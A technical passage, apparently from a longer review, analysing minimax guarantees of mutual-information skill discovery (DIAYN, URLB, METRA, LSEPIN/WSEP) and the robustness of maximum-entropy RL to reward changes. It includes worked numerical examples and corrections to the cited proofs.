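The theorem does not account for how likely each task is. Suppose 80% of the tasks an agent will face put a large reward in end state 3, and 10% each put it in end states 1 and 2. The agent will move fully to lever C, A or B respectively, so its average penalty is the average divergence of these levers from its starting point. This average is lowest when the agent starts at the mean of the levers, weighted by how often it needs each one, which is (0.37, 0.37, 0.26).

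| Start | Average cost over these tasks | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by task frequency | 0.081 | 0.391 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.185 | 0.310 |

The coin toss has more than twice the average loss, but its worst-case loss is about a fifth lower. It would be the best starting point on average if half the tasks required lever A and half required lever B. If most tasks require lever C, an agent that starts with the coin toss is prepared for a different mix of tasks than the one it will face.

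But the task frequencies may be unknown. Regan and Boutilier point out that minimax regret gives a guarantee for every feasible reward, while a method that averages over rewards needs a prior and gives no such bound. They also prefer regret to maximin, which maximizes the worst-case return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary minimizing the return sets them all to zero, so every policy has the same worst case and maximin cannot rank the policies. Regret compares a policy with the best one for the same reward, so a reward of zero everywhere causes no regret.

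Ji and colleagues prove an average-case lower bound, over random rewards, for an agent that picks its best skill. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution such as the uniform one. The expected return of the best skill is then at least about half the mutual information between skills and states, in nats.

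This bound can be loose, and it does not rank sets of skills. With three end states and a uniform b, each reward has variance 3. An agent with skills A and B earns 0.684 on average, while the bound guarantees only 0.154. If it also learns lever C, the average rises to 0.724, but the mutual information falls from 0.310 to 0.237 when the agent uses the three levers equally often. Ji and colleagues give a similar example with two starting states. From one, the agent can reach two clearly distinct destinations, and from the other it can reach three that are harder to tell apart. The first has more mutual information, but the second allows a higher average return.

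If the distribution of rewards favours some states over others, even the lower bound no longer holds. Ji and colleagues prove that the mutual information can then be arbitrarily large while the benefit of choosing among skills is arbitrarily close to zero, because an agent may have a great deal of control over things that are irrelevant to every task.

### Exact optimization over every policy

A practical learner trains a single network with limited capacity. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that such a network may not be able to produce some state distributions, which could leave holes in the achievable set or split it into separate regions. They leave open how this would affect the average of the skills.

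The proof still works when the set of distributions has holes, because the redundancy-capacity theorem and the two bounds that repair the proof of the main result hold for any closed set, convex or not. The mean of the skills may fall in a hole, but the agent can still produce it by drawing a skill at random at the start of each episode. However, the guarantee now covers only the policies that the network can represent.

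Suppose the network can't represent lever B. The skills are then A and C in nearly equal proportions, and both lie 0.108 nats from their mean. This is the lowest possible worst case within the network's limits, and it is lower than the original 0.310 because it excludes lever B, which lies 0.783 nats from this mean. If someone later gives the agent a larger network and a task that requires B, the agent starts from a poor position.

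Stopping short of the maximum also increases the worst-case distance. For example, a learner that pulls A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 has about 96% of the maximum mutual information, but its worst-case distance is 39% above the minimum.

The gap can even be infinite. This happens if lever C is replaced with a lever F that leads to the three end states with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and to a fourth end state, which A and B never reach, with probability 0.01. The optimal distribution must include F, because otherwise F would be infinitely far from the mean, but F needs a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴. A learner that ignores F loses almost no information, yet its worst-case distance from the mean is infinite.

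If rewards are between 0 and 1, F can never earn more than 0.01 above the coin toss between A and B, so ignoring it is harmless. The loss is infinite only because the theorem allows unbounded rewards and the learner isn't exact. In practice, mutual information alone is a poor measure of how close a learner is to the minimax starting point.

### Starting from the most even state distribution

An agent can also practise without a reward by visiting all states as evenly as possible, which means maximizing the entropy of the state distribution. The uniform distribution is the KL centre of the set of all distributions over the states, and each distribution concentrated on a single state has a KL divergence of log |S| from it. If the agent can reach any end state at will, maximizing entropy and maximizing mutual information therefore give the same starting point.

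The maximum-entropy and minimax starting points differ when the agent has only partial control. With levers A, B and C, maximum entropy means always pulling C, which has a worst-case loss of 0.426 nats, against 0.310 for a coin toss between A and B. C is closer to the centre of all conceivable distributions, but this doesn't help because the agent only has to move to distributions it can achieve.

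This comparison depends on the KL penalty. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that trains on an average over tasks it proposes itself, but the paper also analyses the worst case, using search time instead of KL. The agent has to find an unknown goal state in a deterministic environment. It explores with a fixed policy until an episode happens to end in the goal, then always returns there. If the policy ends an episode in state g with probability ρ(g), the search takes 1/ρ(g) episodes on average. The worst case is the state that the policy ends in least often, so a uniform distribution over final states minimizes the worst-case search time.

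The levers are random, so an agent could not reliably return to its goal, but the formula for the first success still applies. C is the best start by this measure, because an agent that always pulls C needs at most 3.3 episodes on average to first reach any given end state, while the coin toss between A and B needs 10 to reach end state 3.

Search time grows as 1/ρ(g), while the divergence grows only as log(1/ρ(g)), so minimizing search time penalizes neglected states much more heavily. This is also true when the agent knows how likely each goal is. If three goals have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the agent can reach each at will, the average divergence is lowest when it starts from exactly those probabilities. Gupta and colleagues show that the average search time is lowest when the starting probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the goal probabilities, here (0.586,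 0.207, 0.207). An even starting distribution is more valuable when the agent must discover where the reward is, and KL divergence is the better measure when it already knows the reward and has to change its behaviour.

Random detail in a state can raise entropy without raising mutual information. Suppose that end state 1 contains a screen that shows one of eight random patterns, each of which counts as a separate state. Visiting end state 1 now produces more entropy, and pulling lever A every time gives the highest achievable entropy. The distance from this behaviour to lever B is 1.456 nats, more than four times the minimax value. The coin toss between A and B remains the minimax start, because the pattern gives no information about which lever the agent pulled.

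## What trained agents show, and the objectives proposed instead

The starting point recommended in the theorem is the average of the skills, but few trained agents use it. According to Yang and colleagues, most practical methods adapt from one of the learned skills, and the procedure that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed is impractical. An agent could follow the recommendation by drawing a new skill at random for each episode while it adapts. But a designer who already has the reward can instead try the skills, keep the best one and train it further.

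Which start is better depends on whether practice found the policy that the task needs. For the levers, the table gives the KL divergence between each start and the best policy, which is what the agent pays when the reward is large. (The worked examples with levers, doors and corridors in this section do not come from the cited papers, except where the text names one.)

| Best lever for the reward | Start from the nearer skill | Start from the coin toss between A and B |
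|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.310 |
| B | 0 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.479 | 0.154 |

Starting from the best single skill gives zero divergence on the tasks that the agent practised, but a higher worst case than starting from the average of the skills. For example, with ten rooms and ten doors in each, a task may need a different door in every room. The divergence from any single skill is then infinite, because a skill that always opens door 1 never opens door 2, while the divergence from the average of the skills is 2.303 nats.

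A direct test of the minimax claim would start some agents from the average of their skills and others from different points. It would then compare their worst losses over a wide range of rewards, counting both regret and divergence. None of the experiments below does this. They load pretrained networks, pick a skill for each goal, or train a second controller to choose among skills, and they mostly report average scores on tasks that people selected. They therefore test whether skill learning is useful, and only indirectly test whether the theorem describes it.

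### The 2021 benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a shared test for agents that practise without a reward. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each, such as walking, flipping or reaching a corner. An agent practises for up to two million steps, then starts from its pretrained networks and trains on the task's reward for 100,000 steps with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

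The benchmark compares eight pretraining methods that share the same learning algorithm and differ only in the reward they generate during practice. DIAYN, APS and SMM learn skills. ICM, RND and Disagreement reward the agent for reaching situations that its own predictions handle badly, and APT and ProtoRL reward it for visiting varied states. Averaging the published scores over each body's four tasks gives the following, for agents that see only camera images and practise for the full two million steps:

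| Pretraining | Learns skills | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 119 | 224 |
| DIAYN | yes | 147 | 266 |
| APS | yes | 69 | 208 |
| SMM | yes | 55 | 190 |
| Disagreement | no | 367 | 197 |
| RND | no | 281 | 381 |
| ICM | no | 251 | 325 |
| ProtoRL | no | 269 | 191 |
| APT | no | 61 | 163 |

DIAYN helped a little, but the best method scored two and a half times as much on the walker. APS and SMM did worse than no pretraining. Laskin and colleagues concluded that skill-based methods did worse than the other two groups. No method solved the benchmark. The best reached 40–70% of the score of an agent trained on the task's reward for two million steps.

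APS is an exception that the summary does not show. When agents received the robot's coordinates instead of images and practised for only 100,000 steps, APS led on all four tasks for the four-legged robot, scoring 664 on walking against 265 for the next best method. APS estimates mutual information as the spread of all visited states minus the spread within each skill, so part of its reward is for novelty.

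In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance after fine-tuning stayed flat or fell as pretraining grew longer. That would be odd if training steadily approached the theorem's ideal skills.

Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill sets were too small. Their version of DIAYN had 16 skills and drew a new one every 50 steps rather than once per episode. Sixteen skills can carry at most log 16, or 2.77 nats, of information. In this benchmark an episode continues after the robot falls over, so the easiest skills to recognize may be different ways of lying on the ground. Earlier tests often ended the episode at a fall, which gave the agent an indirect signal to stay upright.

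If this explanation is right, the result does not contradict the theorem. Once a classifier can tell sixteen sprawled poses apart, the objective is at its limit for sixteen codes, so standing up cannot increase it. The exact maximum over all policies has to cover every reachable state, including standing. An average of sprawled poses leaves out standing, so its worst-case cost is infinite, and it is very different from the starting point that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed.

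Another explanation, from Yang and colleagues, is that walking and flipping require a specific sequence of states, whereas mutual-information skills divide up the state space. This is less convincing as an objection to the theory, because a reward for walking can still be a reward on states if the state includes the robot's velocity and posture. It is more convincing as an explanation of why a classifier that looks at single states may never lead a robot to learn a gait.

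### Later methods

The benchmark's verdict is now out of date. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, reported that their skill-learning method outperformed earlier skill methods on it by a factor of 1.79, and the next best exploration method by 1.18. *CIC* stands for contrastive intrinsic control. In the notation of *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), where τ is a transition between states and q(τ, z) is a learned score for how well τ fits skill z, its objective is

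H(τ) + E[q(τ_i, z_i) − log (1/N) Σ_j exp q(τ_j, z_i)].

The part in brackets is the duality formula with q as the reward, so it alone already estimates the mutual information from below. Adding the entropy H(τ) also rewards the agent for varied movement. CIC's success is therefore evidence for mutual information combined with exploration, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) then reported near-optimal scores from camera images. It also noted as a limitation that the environment is almost the same during pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes the benchmark easier for an agent that learns a predictive model of its surroundings. Pretraining still helped when the environment changed, but the paper leaves more adaptable behaviours, possibly through skills, to future work.

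METRA, a 2024 paper, argues that distinguishable skills need not cover much of the state space, because two skills that stop one step apart can be as recognizable as two that stop a hundred steps apart. It therefore abandons mutual information as its stated objective and replaces the KL divergence inside it with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are.

In METRA, each skill is a direction z, a vector of length 1. A network φ places every state at a point in a space of the same dimension, and the agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z. If we ignore discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the distance travelled in direction z. To stop the network from inflating these distances, a constraint keeps neighbouring states at most 1 apart. States that φ places far apart therefore take many steps to connect.

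Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information explains much of METRA's success after all. METRA's implementation enforces the constraint only on average over transitions. After 20 million steps of training on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the average squared step length was 0.988, but individual steps varied widely around it. With an average constraint, the objective for φ is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and skills:

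E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[log E_{z′} exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)],

where z′ is a random skill.

However, the policy's reward keeps only the first term. Since z′ is equally likely to point in any direction, the second term depends only on the step's length and becomes more negative as the step grows. This term discourages movement, so dropping it encourages exploration.

Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method on this analysis, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains φ directly on the lower bound and rewards the policy with the first term. Over ten runs per setting, CSF performed roughly on par with METRA and better than DIAYN, CIC and two other methods in most settings. The tests measured how many distinct positions the agent visited and how long it stayed at a given goal after choosing a skill for that goal. Zheng and colleagues also trained a controller to choose skills for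 tasks such as jumping hurdles. They did not test fine-tuning from the average of the skills.

When Zheng and colleagues restored the second term, so that the policy maximized the mutual-information bound alone, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. Their conclusion that mutual information can still produce strong skill learners holds for the network φ but needs qualifying for the policy. This ablation is more relevant to the theorem than the comparison is, because the theorem concerns skills that maximize I(s; z) exactly, and the best current agents of this kind are deliberately trained on a different objective.

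Regret-aware skill discovery, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, shares terms with the theorem but addresses a different problem. It sets up a min-max game between a generator that proposes skills and a policy that learns them. "Regret" here measures how far the policy is from mastering a proposed skill, and the generator favours skills with room for improvement. The game takes place during practice, under rewards the agent creates itself. Eysenbach and colleagues use regret for the return an agent loses on an outside task after adapting. A good result for the regret-aware method is therefore evidence about how to practise efficiently, not about the minimax starting point.

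### The cost of starting from the nearest skill

Yang and colleagues analyse the agent that designers actually build, one that starts from the learned skill closest to the best policy ρ⁺ for the task. Their worst-case adaptation cost is

WAC = max over r of min over skills z of KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ⁺).

This cost has no regret term, because the agent always moves all the way to ρ⁺. It also puts the starting skill first in the KL divergence, whereas the theorem penalizes KL(ρ* ‖ ρ), with the starting point second. The change is small for the levers, where the cost of reaching C from A is 0.426 instead of 0.479. It can be large in other environments, because one quantity can be infinite while the other is finite. The theorem's penalty is infinite if the best policy visits a state that the starting point never visits, while this cost is infinite if the starting skill visits a state that the best policy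 never visits.

Their argument rests on an identity. With ρ̄ for the mean of the skills and d_max for the maximum mutual information, the skills' average distance to any ρ⁺ is

Σ_z p(z) · KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ⁺) = d_max + KL(ρ̄ ‖ ρ⁺).

All sets of skills that maximize mutual information have the same mean, so the right side is the same for all of them. Now set aside the skill z that is farthest from ρ⁺. The nearest of the others can't be farther away than their average, so its distance is at most

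[d_max + KL(ρ̄ ‖ ρ⁺) − p(z) · KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ⁺)] / (1 − p(z)).

This bound falls as the farthest skill becomes more probable, because the other skills must then be closer on average. A set of skills is at risk when the skill that could be farthest is very improbable.

To detect such sets, Yang and colleagues propose a measure called LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness". It is the smallest value, over all skills z, of the mutual information between the visited state and whether the agent was following z. It is low if some skill is rare or resembles the others.

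Mutual information alone cannot tell good sets from bad ones when several sets reach the maximum. The six levers with the orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), all 0.201 nats from the uniform distribution, are a case of this. Two choices of three skills compare as follows. The bound in the table is for a reward that makes the unlearned lever (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) the best:

| Skills | Probabilities | Mutual information | LSEPIN | Bound | True worst-case cost |
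|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.33 each | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.214 | 0.208 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.42, 0.11, 0.47 | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.402 | 0.220 |

The first set is more evenly spread, and its LSEPIN is four times higher. Its bound on the adaptation cost is nearly 50% lower, but its true cost is only about 5% lower. Yang and colleagues state their theorem as if more separable skills always had a lower adaptation cost, but their proof only shows that a bound on the cost is lower. To connect LSEPIN to the worst case over all tasks, they also assume that the best policies for different tasks are equally far from the mean and that the state space is large.

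LSEPIN also doesn't indicate how many skills to learn. An agent that pulls all six levers equally often has an LSEPIN of 0.040, lower than that of the first set, but it already has the best lever for every task and needs no adaptation.

Drawing skill codes uniformly, as DIAYN does, can reduce diversity further. In an example by Yang and colleagues, four vertices lie at the maximum distance from the mean, but the four average to that mean only if their probabilities are unequal. A learner with four equally likely codes therefore reaches the maximum only by putting two codes at one vertex and two at another.

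LSEPIN does not help with a policy like lever C, which is closer to the mean than the skills are. A and B are the only skills that maximize mutual information in that case, so there is no other set of skills to choose.

### What the Wasserstein distance changes

To reach such policies, Yang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. To turn one distribution into another, probability must be moved between states. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times a distance chosen for that pair of states. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and stays finite when two skills visit different states.

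The proposed objective WSEP (Wasserstein separability) is the sum of the distances between all pairs of skills, counted in both directions. It doesn't include a mean, so a skill doesn't need to be at maximum distance from a centre.

Suppose that moving one unit of probability between any two end states counts as a distance of 1. The distance from A to B is then 0.7, and C is 0.45 from each. An agent with three skills scores 3.2 if it learns A, B and C, but 2.8 if it learns A twice and B once, so it learns all three levers. Yang and colleagues work through a very similar environment, in which mutual information selects two of three vertices and WSEP selects all three.

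The result depends on the cost of moving between states. If the end states lie along a corridor at 0, 1 and 10 metres, and the cost is the distance in metres, A and B are only 0.7 apart, while C is 2.25 from A and 2.05 from B. An agent with two skills now learns A and C. This is sensible if the task's reward depends on position, but someone has to supply the right distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may take strong prior knowledge, and they hope to learn a representation in which nearby points represent states that are easy to reach from one another. METRA's φ is an attempt to learn such a representation.

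Larger distances between skills are not always better. Suppose an agent can stop at 0, 6, 9 or 10 metres and may learn two skills. WSEP selects 0 and 10, which leaves the missed stops 4 metres and 1 metre from the nearest skill. With 0 and 9 the gaps would be 3 metres and 1 metre. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a drawing with four vertices. Their bound on the average gap, which they call the mean adaptation cost, is

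[Σ_z L_z − WSEP] / (number of missed vertices × number of skills),

where L_z is the sum of the distances from skill z to all vertices. (The theorem as printed multiplies WSEP by the number of skills minus one, which the proof does not support. With four equidistant vertices, one unit apart, and three skills, the printed version gives −1 for a true gap of 1, while the version in the proof gives exactly 1.) Raising WSEP lowers the bound only if the first sum stays put, and changing the skills changes that sum.

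The minimax result also does not carry over to the Wasserstein distance as easily as Yang and colleagues suggest. In an appendix, they replace KL with this distance in the mutual-information objective and state that the average of the resulting skills is again a worst-case robust starting point. Suppose an agent can choose to end in a hall or in any of three rooms off it, and the distance between two places is the number of doors between them. Their objective selects the three rooms equally often, and the average of those skills is 4/3 from each room. A policy that always ends in the hall is only 1 from each room, so it is the better worst-case starting point. The proof for KL divergence uses the fact that the mean of a set of distributions minimizes their average divergence, which is not generally true for the Wasserstein distance.

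### Finding every vertex

WSEP can still miss vertices, for instance when one vertex lies so close to another that a duplicate elsewhere scores higher. Yang and colleagues therefore propose an iterative method called PWSEP (projected WSEP). Each round learns one new skill, as far as possible from every mixture of the skills found so far:

maximize over z: min over mixtures m of the earlier skills of W(ρ(s | z), m),

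where W is the Wasserstein distance.

With the levers and unit costs, the first round might find A. The second finds B, at distance 0.7. The third finds C, because no mixture of A and B comes closer to it than 0.2. Every policy is a mixture of these three, so the distance in the fourth round is zero and the method stops.

The distance to the set of mixtures of the vertices already found is a convex function, so its maximum over the achievable set occurs at a vertex. A vertex the agent has not found cannot be a mixture of those it has found, so its distance to that set is positive. Each round therefore adds a new vertex until none are left. KL divergence could not replace this distance because it can be infinite.

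The proof assumes that every round finds the true maximum, which neural-network training does not guarantee. A whole face of the achievable set can also be equally far from the earlier skills, in which case the learner may stop at a point that is not a vertex. Yang and colleagues temporarily add such a point to the set and continue. Much of their analysis relies on a strictly convex distance, but the unit-cost distance in their own example is the total variation distance, which they say elsewhere is not strictly convex. Even if all of this works, PWSEP needs one round for every vertex.

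### What the experiments of Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, and their experiments are small. The first trains agents in a two-dimensional maze and measures how far apart the learned skills are:

| Training objective | Mutual information | LSEPIN | WSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with state entropy | 787.9 | 161.5 | 15.3 |
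| The same plus LSEPIN, estimated with a classifier | 1060.6 | 244.6 | 23.5 |
| The same plus LSEPIN, estimated from distances | 965.6 | 243.4 | 29.3 |
| WSEP | 1090.0 | 286.7 | 30.9 |
| PWSEP | 942.3 | 193.2 | 31.6 |

The first two columns come from an estimator that adds up logarithms of distances between 4,000 sampled states, so the values are not in nats, and the estimator gives higher scores to skills that are far apart as well as recognizable. Even so, the agent trained on mutual information with an entropy bonus scored lowest on mutual information. Either training stopped well short of the maximum or the estimator measures something rather different from the objective. Both possibilities make it hard to infer that a trained agent has learned the theorem's ideal skills.

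PWSEP did not achieve its guaranteed result in the maze. The last skill it learned moved away from the others but did not enter an unvisited branch. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum.

In the second experiment, the Ant robot has to reach given positions. An untrained agent scored −0.95, and an agent trained on mutual information plus LSEPIN scored −0.46. DADS, an older skill-learning method whose original code includes tuning for this kind of robot, scored −0.37. When the measures used all of the robot's state variables, the score across these agents correlated at 0.95 with LSEPIN, 0.93 with WSEP and 0.92 with plain mutual information. Yang and colleagues take this as empirical support for their theorems.

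Correlations across three agents are very weak support. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, about one time in five. One of the agents was untrained, so almost any measure of skill quality would rank it last. The differences between correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95 cannot show that the new measures predict adaptation better than mutual information does.

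## How maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is robust to changes in the reward

DIAYN pays its skills a bonus for acting randomly, which the theory of Eysenbach and colleagues leaves out. The same bonus defines a widely used method called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL. Here the agent knows its reward r(s, a) from the start and maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + α · H(π(· | s_t)) ].

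H(π(· | s)) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), and the temperature α sets its weight. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for simulated robots, trains a policy to maximize J. Ordinary reinforcement learning always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the policy that maximizes J gives every action a nonzero probability.

Researchers had long conjectured that such random policies cope better when the reward or the environment changes after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this. Their agent differs from the skill learner because it has a reward to train on, but that reward may be wrong. (The numerical examples below, the check of the theorem's budget and the reconciliation of two statements about temperature do not come from the cited papers,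 except where the text names one.)

### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and Levine fixes the environment, a finite reward r and the temperature α = 1. It considers policies that give every action positive probability. The theorem states that there is a positive budget ε for which, for every such policy,

min over r′ in R(π) of E_π[ Σ_t r′(s_t, a_t) ] = J(π),

R(π) = { r′ : E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp(r(s_t, a) − r′(s_t, a)) ] ≤ ε }.

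An adversary sees the policy π and replaces the reward r with whichever reward r′ in the robust set R(π) gives the lowest return. J(π) is that lowest return, so the policy's return is at least J(π) under every reward in the set, and maximizing J gives the best such guarantee.

### Derivation from the duality formula

The result follows from the duality formula for KL divergence. Take one state with |A| actions, let q be the policy π in that state and let p be the uniform distribution U over the actions. Then KL(π‖U) = log |A| − H(π), and the formula becomes

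H(π) = min over f of { log Σ_a exp f(a) − E_π[f] },

where f assigns a number to each action. The minimizing f is log π, up to a constant. Adding the expected reward to both sides and writing r′ = r − f gives

E_π[r] + H(π) = min over r′ of { E_π[r′] + log Σ_a exp(r(a) − r′(a)) }.

The last term is a penalty on the adversary for lowering rewards. If the adversary adds a constant to r′, the return rises by that constant and the penalty falls by the same amount, so it can always pick a version with a penalty of exactly zero. The minimum is therefore the same if we drop the penalty and require instead that

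Σ_a exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1.

The worst reward in this set is r′ = r − log π. It adds extra reward for actions that the policy rarely takes, and very little for actions that it almost always takes. For an episode of T steps, the same argument applies in every state that the agent visits.

### Where the result comes from

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, an earlier version of the work, trace the idea to a game that Grünwald and Dawid analysed in 2004. One player chooses a probability distribution π. A forecaster then chooses a distribution q and, when outcome a occurs, loses −log q(a), which is large if the forecast gave a little probability. The forecaster's best choice is q = π, and the expected loss is then the entropy of π:

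H(π) = min over q of E_π[−log q].

The first player therefore chooses the distribution with the most entropy, because it is the hardest for the forecaster to predict. Ziebart and co-authors extended this result to conditional distributions, such as a policy's action probabilities given the state.

Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 theorem adds an ordinary reward, r(s, a). The adversary picks a forecast q of the agent's actions, and the agent receives r(s, a) − log q(a | s), the ordinary reward plus the adversary's forecasting loss. The robust set consists of all rewards of this form. The forecast corresponds to the function f in the duality formula, since f = log q satisfies the constraint with equality.

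### A two-armed bandit

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a bandit, a problem with a single decision. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2 and arm 2 a reward of 1. Here the MaxEnt policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp r(a), so it chooses arm 1 with probability 0.731 and arm 2 with probability 0.269.

The worst-case reward is 2 − log 0.731 = 2.313 for arm 1 and 1 − log 0.269 = 2.313 for arm 2, so the agent earns the same whichever arm it pulls. J is also 2.313, since the expected original reward is 0.731 · 2 + 0.269 · 1 = 1.731 and the entropy is 0.582.

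A guaranteed return of 2.313 is possible, even though no arm's original reward exceeds 2, because the adversary can choose only rewards that are higher than the original. The constraint requires the positive terms exp(r(a) − r′(a)) to add up to at most 1, so no single term can exceed 1, and r′(a) ≥ r(a) for every action. With two or more actions, every inequality is strict. The original reward (2, 1) is not in the set, since its terms add up to 2.

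Eysenbach and Levine acknowledged this in 2019, calling the rewards in the set "easier" than the original. The 2021 paper also warns that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The 2021 set is somewhat more flexible because its constraint is an average over the visited states, so the adversary may lower the rewards in one state if it raises them enough in another.

### A set that contains the original reward

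Subtracting log |A| from every reward makes the theorem more useful. In episodes of fixed length, this lowers the objective of every policy by the same amount, so the MaxEnt policy stays the same. If the agent can end an episode early, the subtraction can change the policy, because it makes long episodes less attractive. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that adding a constant to the reward does not change the policy.

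Applying the theorem to r − log |A| gives the robust set

(1/|A|) · Σ_a exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1.

The original reward now lies on the boundary of the set, because each of its terms is 1. The guarantee becomes E_π[r] + H(π) − log |A|, which equals E_π[r] − KL(π‖U). In the bandit, log 2 = 0.693, and three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Return under the original reward | Guarantee for the set as first written | Guarantee for the shifted set |
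|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.307 |
| MaxEnt policy | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | 2.193 | 1.5 |

The MaxEnt policy gives up 0.269 if the original reward is correct, and in exchange its guarantee is 0.313 higher than that of always choosing arm 1. (The latter can't be said to attain its worst case, but the adversary can bring its return as close to 1.307 as it likes.)

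For example, suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1.4 instead of 2 and arm 2 gives 2.727 instead of 1, which is just inside the shifted set. An agent that always chooses arm 1 gets 1.4, while the MaxEnt policy gets 1.757 on average.

### What the budget does

The theorem says that a positive ε exists for which the lowest return equals J(π). However, the formula for entropy, applied in each visited state, shows that every reward r′ satisfies

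E_π[ Σ_t r′ ] ≥ J(π) − E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp(r − r′) ] ≥ J(π) − ε.

The adversary attains this bound by choosing r′ = r − log π − ε/T, so the lowest return is J(π) − ε. With a budget of ε = 0.5, each arm of the bandit has a worst-case reward of 1.813.

The proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and then treats the two minimum values as equal, but they differ by the size of the penalty at the optimum, which is ε. This error does not change which policy is best, because the difference is ε for every policy.

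A positive budget is useful because it can bring the original reward into the set. Setting ε = T · log |A| does this and lowers the guarantee accordingly, which has the same effect as subtracting log |A| from the reward at every step.

### Which errors in the reward are covered

In the shifted set, with a general temperature α, the constraint is

(1/|A|) · Σ_a exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 1.

No single term can exceed |A|, so no action's reward can fall by more than α log |A|, which is 0.693 for the bandit at α = 1. If one action's reward falls, another's must rise, because a term above 1 requires another below 1. If arm 1's reward is 0.5 lower than the agent was told, the reward function is in the set only if arm 2's reward is at least 1.046 higher. This condition is easier to meet with many actions. With 100 actions, the same fall in one can be offset by a rise of only 0.007 in each of the others.

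The guarantee therefore does not cover a large hidden penalty. Suppose arm 1 really gives a reward of −8, perhaps because it causes damage that the designer forgot to include, and arm 2 still gives 1. The MaxEnt policy earns −5.58, far below its guarantee of 1.620. Raising the budget to about 10 would bring this reward into the set, but it would lower the guarantee to −7.69, roughly what the agent could guarantee if every reward were 10 lower.

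The second worked example in the 2021 paper shows the same need for compensation when actions are continuous. An agent chooses a number a between −10 and 10 and pays a penalty (a − a*)² for missing a desired action a*. The adversary moves the desired action by Δ and also halves the weight of the penalty. The set then contains this change if

Δ² + ½ log(2π) ≤ ε/T.

The paper's version has an extra log 20 on the left, which the integral does not produce and which makes the set look smaller than it is. With a budget of log 20 per step, which is the shift that brings the original reward into the set for a range of length 20, the desired action can move by up to 1.44. This depends on halving the penalty. If a* is in the middle of the range and the adversary moves it without halving the weight, any move, however small, puts the changed reward outside the set.

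### Two statements about temperature

Eysenbach and Levine make two statements about α that seem to conflict. In the main text, they advise a larger entropy coefficient for anyone who wants a larger robust set. In an appendix, they find that increasing the temperature makes the policy less robust, because the robust set for a high temperature is a strict subset of the set for a lower one. The advice comes from a lemma about changes in the dynamics, where the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, while the appendix concerns changes in the reward. (The appendix also asks which other rewards a set contains if it has to contain a given one. Its text favours small temperatures and then concludes that large ones cover more.)

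Subtracting α log |A| from the reward resolves the conflict. The sets in the appendix do not include this shift, and their guarantee is J(π), which contains the entropy bonus and so rises with the temperature. The table gives the results for the bandit:

| Temperature α | Probability of arm 1 | Return under the original reward | Guarantee without the shift | Guarantee with the shift | Largest possible fall of one reward with the shift |
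|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 1.993 | 2.001 | 1.863 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 1.550 | 4.991 | 1.525 | 3.466 |

Without the shift, a reward of 2.5 for both arms is in the set at temperatures 0.2 and 1 but not at 5. The guaranteed return at α = 5 is 4.991, and no policy can earn more than 2.5 under this reward, so the set must exclude it. The set shrinks because the guaranteed return has risen.

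With the shift, the set always contains the original reward. It grows with α because α · log of the average of exp((r − r′)/α) falls as α rises, so the condition that this quantity be at most zero becomes easier to meet. As α approaches zero, the set shrinks to the rewards that are at least as high as r for every action. As α grows without limit, the set approaches all rewards whose average over the actions is at least that of r. In that limit, the MaxEnt policy picks actions uniformly at random, so its return depends only on this average.

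A higher temperature therefore covers a larger set of rewards, with a lower guarantee. The advice in the main text is right about the size of that set, but a designer still has to decide how wrong the reward might be before choosing α.

### Experiments with altered rewards

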